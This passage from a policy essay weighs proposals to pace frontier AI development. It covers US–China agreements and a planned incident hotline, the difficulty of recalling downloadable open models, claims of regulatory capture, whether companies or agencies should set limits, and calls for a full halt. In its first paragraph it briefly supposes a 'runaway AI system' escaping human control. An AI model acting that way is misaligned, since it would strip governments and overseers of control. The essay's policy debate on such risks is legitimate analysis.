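The United States and China have agreed on several statements about AI but have not limited its development. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei has praised the White House for taking steps in September 2026 to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline could help the two governments respond to a runaway AI system, but it would not commit either to slow down.

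The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (全球人工智能治理倡议) of October 2023 says that people must stay in control of AI, but it also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Amodei's second step would create something close to such a group, and his third would keep the export controls. China's government prefers wider institutions, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization.

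The United States could relax its chip controls in return for limits that inspectors could verify, but the controls protect the lead that American companies need if they are to slow down before China agrees. If the United States relaxed them first and the talks failed, the companies would have less time to spare. *AI 2040*, a plan that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed with Lawfare, describes a future in which the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence.

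### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models openly, so anyone can download the files and run or modify them. Some American developers do the same. Developers cannot recall these models under any agreement, because copies may be on computers all over the world. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it if someone discovers a danger.

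A test at release may also miss capabilities that an open model gains later, because others can train it further. Ivanov found that models improve even at the same perplexity, which suggests that further training could matter a great deal, although he compared different models and didn't follow one over time. A regulator would have to estimate how much the most capable user could improve the model.

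Open models have mostly lagged behind the best closed ones, so when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, governments and companies have some months to prepare before it appears in a model that anyone can download. They can use that time, for example, to fix software that the model can break into. Slowing only the closed models would shorten this warning period.

### Would pacing protect the leaders?

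David Sacks called the September appeals a bid for regulatory capture. A law along Amodei's lines would not directly burden small companies, since it would apply only at or near the frontier. A capability threshold would even help followers at first, because they could catch up while the leaders waited below it.

The leaders would gain their advantage later, when a follower reached the threshold and couldn't overtake them until it had comparable safeguards. Companies with large safety teams would probably qualify first. In November, for example, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, which a smaller company might be unable to match. Meanwhile, the leaders would keep their existing customers. Publishing safety methods and charging small companies less for tests would reduce this advantage. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to examine the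 terms of a limit, but it doesn't show that every limit would protect the leaders.

### Should companies set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thinks evaluators need legal authority like that of bank supervisors. He expects evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for much less pay than its staff to end up applying for jobs there.

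Amodei's November plan addresses part of this, because an agency would have the final say and companies couldn't revise the rules on their own. He also wrote that following the rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI's plan is more exposed to Karpf's criticism, since it doesn't name an enforcer. But public enforcement wouldn't solve the salary problem, because government examiners could also leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

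### Is pacing too weak?

Some critics want to stop AI development rather than slow it. Davidmanheim wants to halt all training until developers have agreed on rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe.

If the danger is close, these critics are right that a modest slowdown gains little time. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of China and six months of progress away from a dangerous model. At two-thirds speed they would reach it in nine months, a delay of only three months. If they stopped completely for nine months and then resumed, they would reach it in 15, a delay of nine. If the dangerous model were 18 months of progress away, either approach would delay it by nine months. Slowing down would also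 let researchers study each new generation of models along the way.

A ban and a capability threshold both need a test for when development may resume. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If so, a government would have to keep the limit in place indefinitely or lift it on weak evidence. An indefinite halt would need China's participation, because if American companies with a nine-month lead stopped alone, Chinese developers would catch up in that time.
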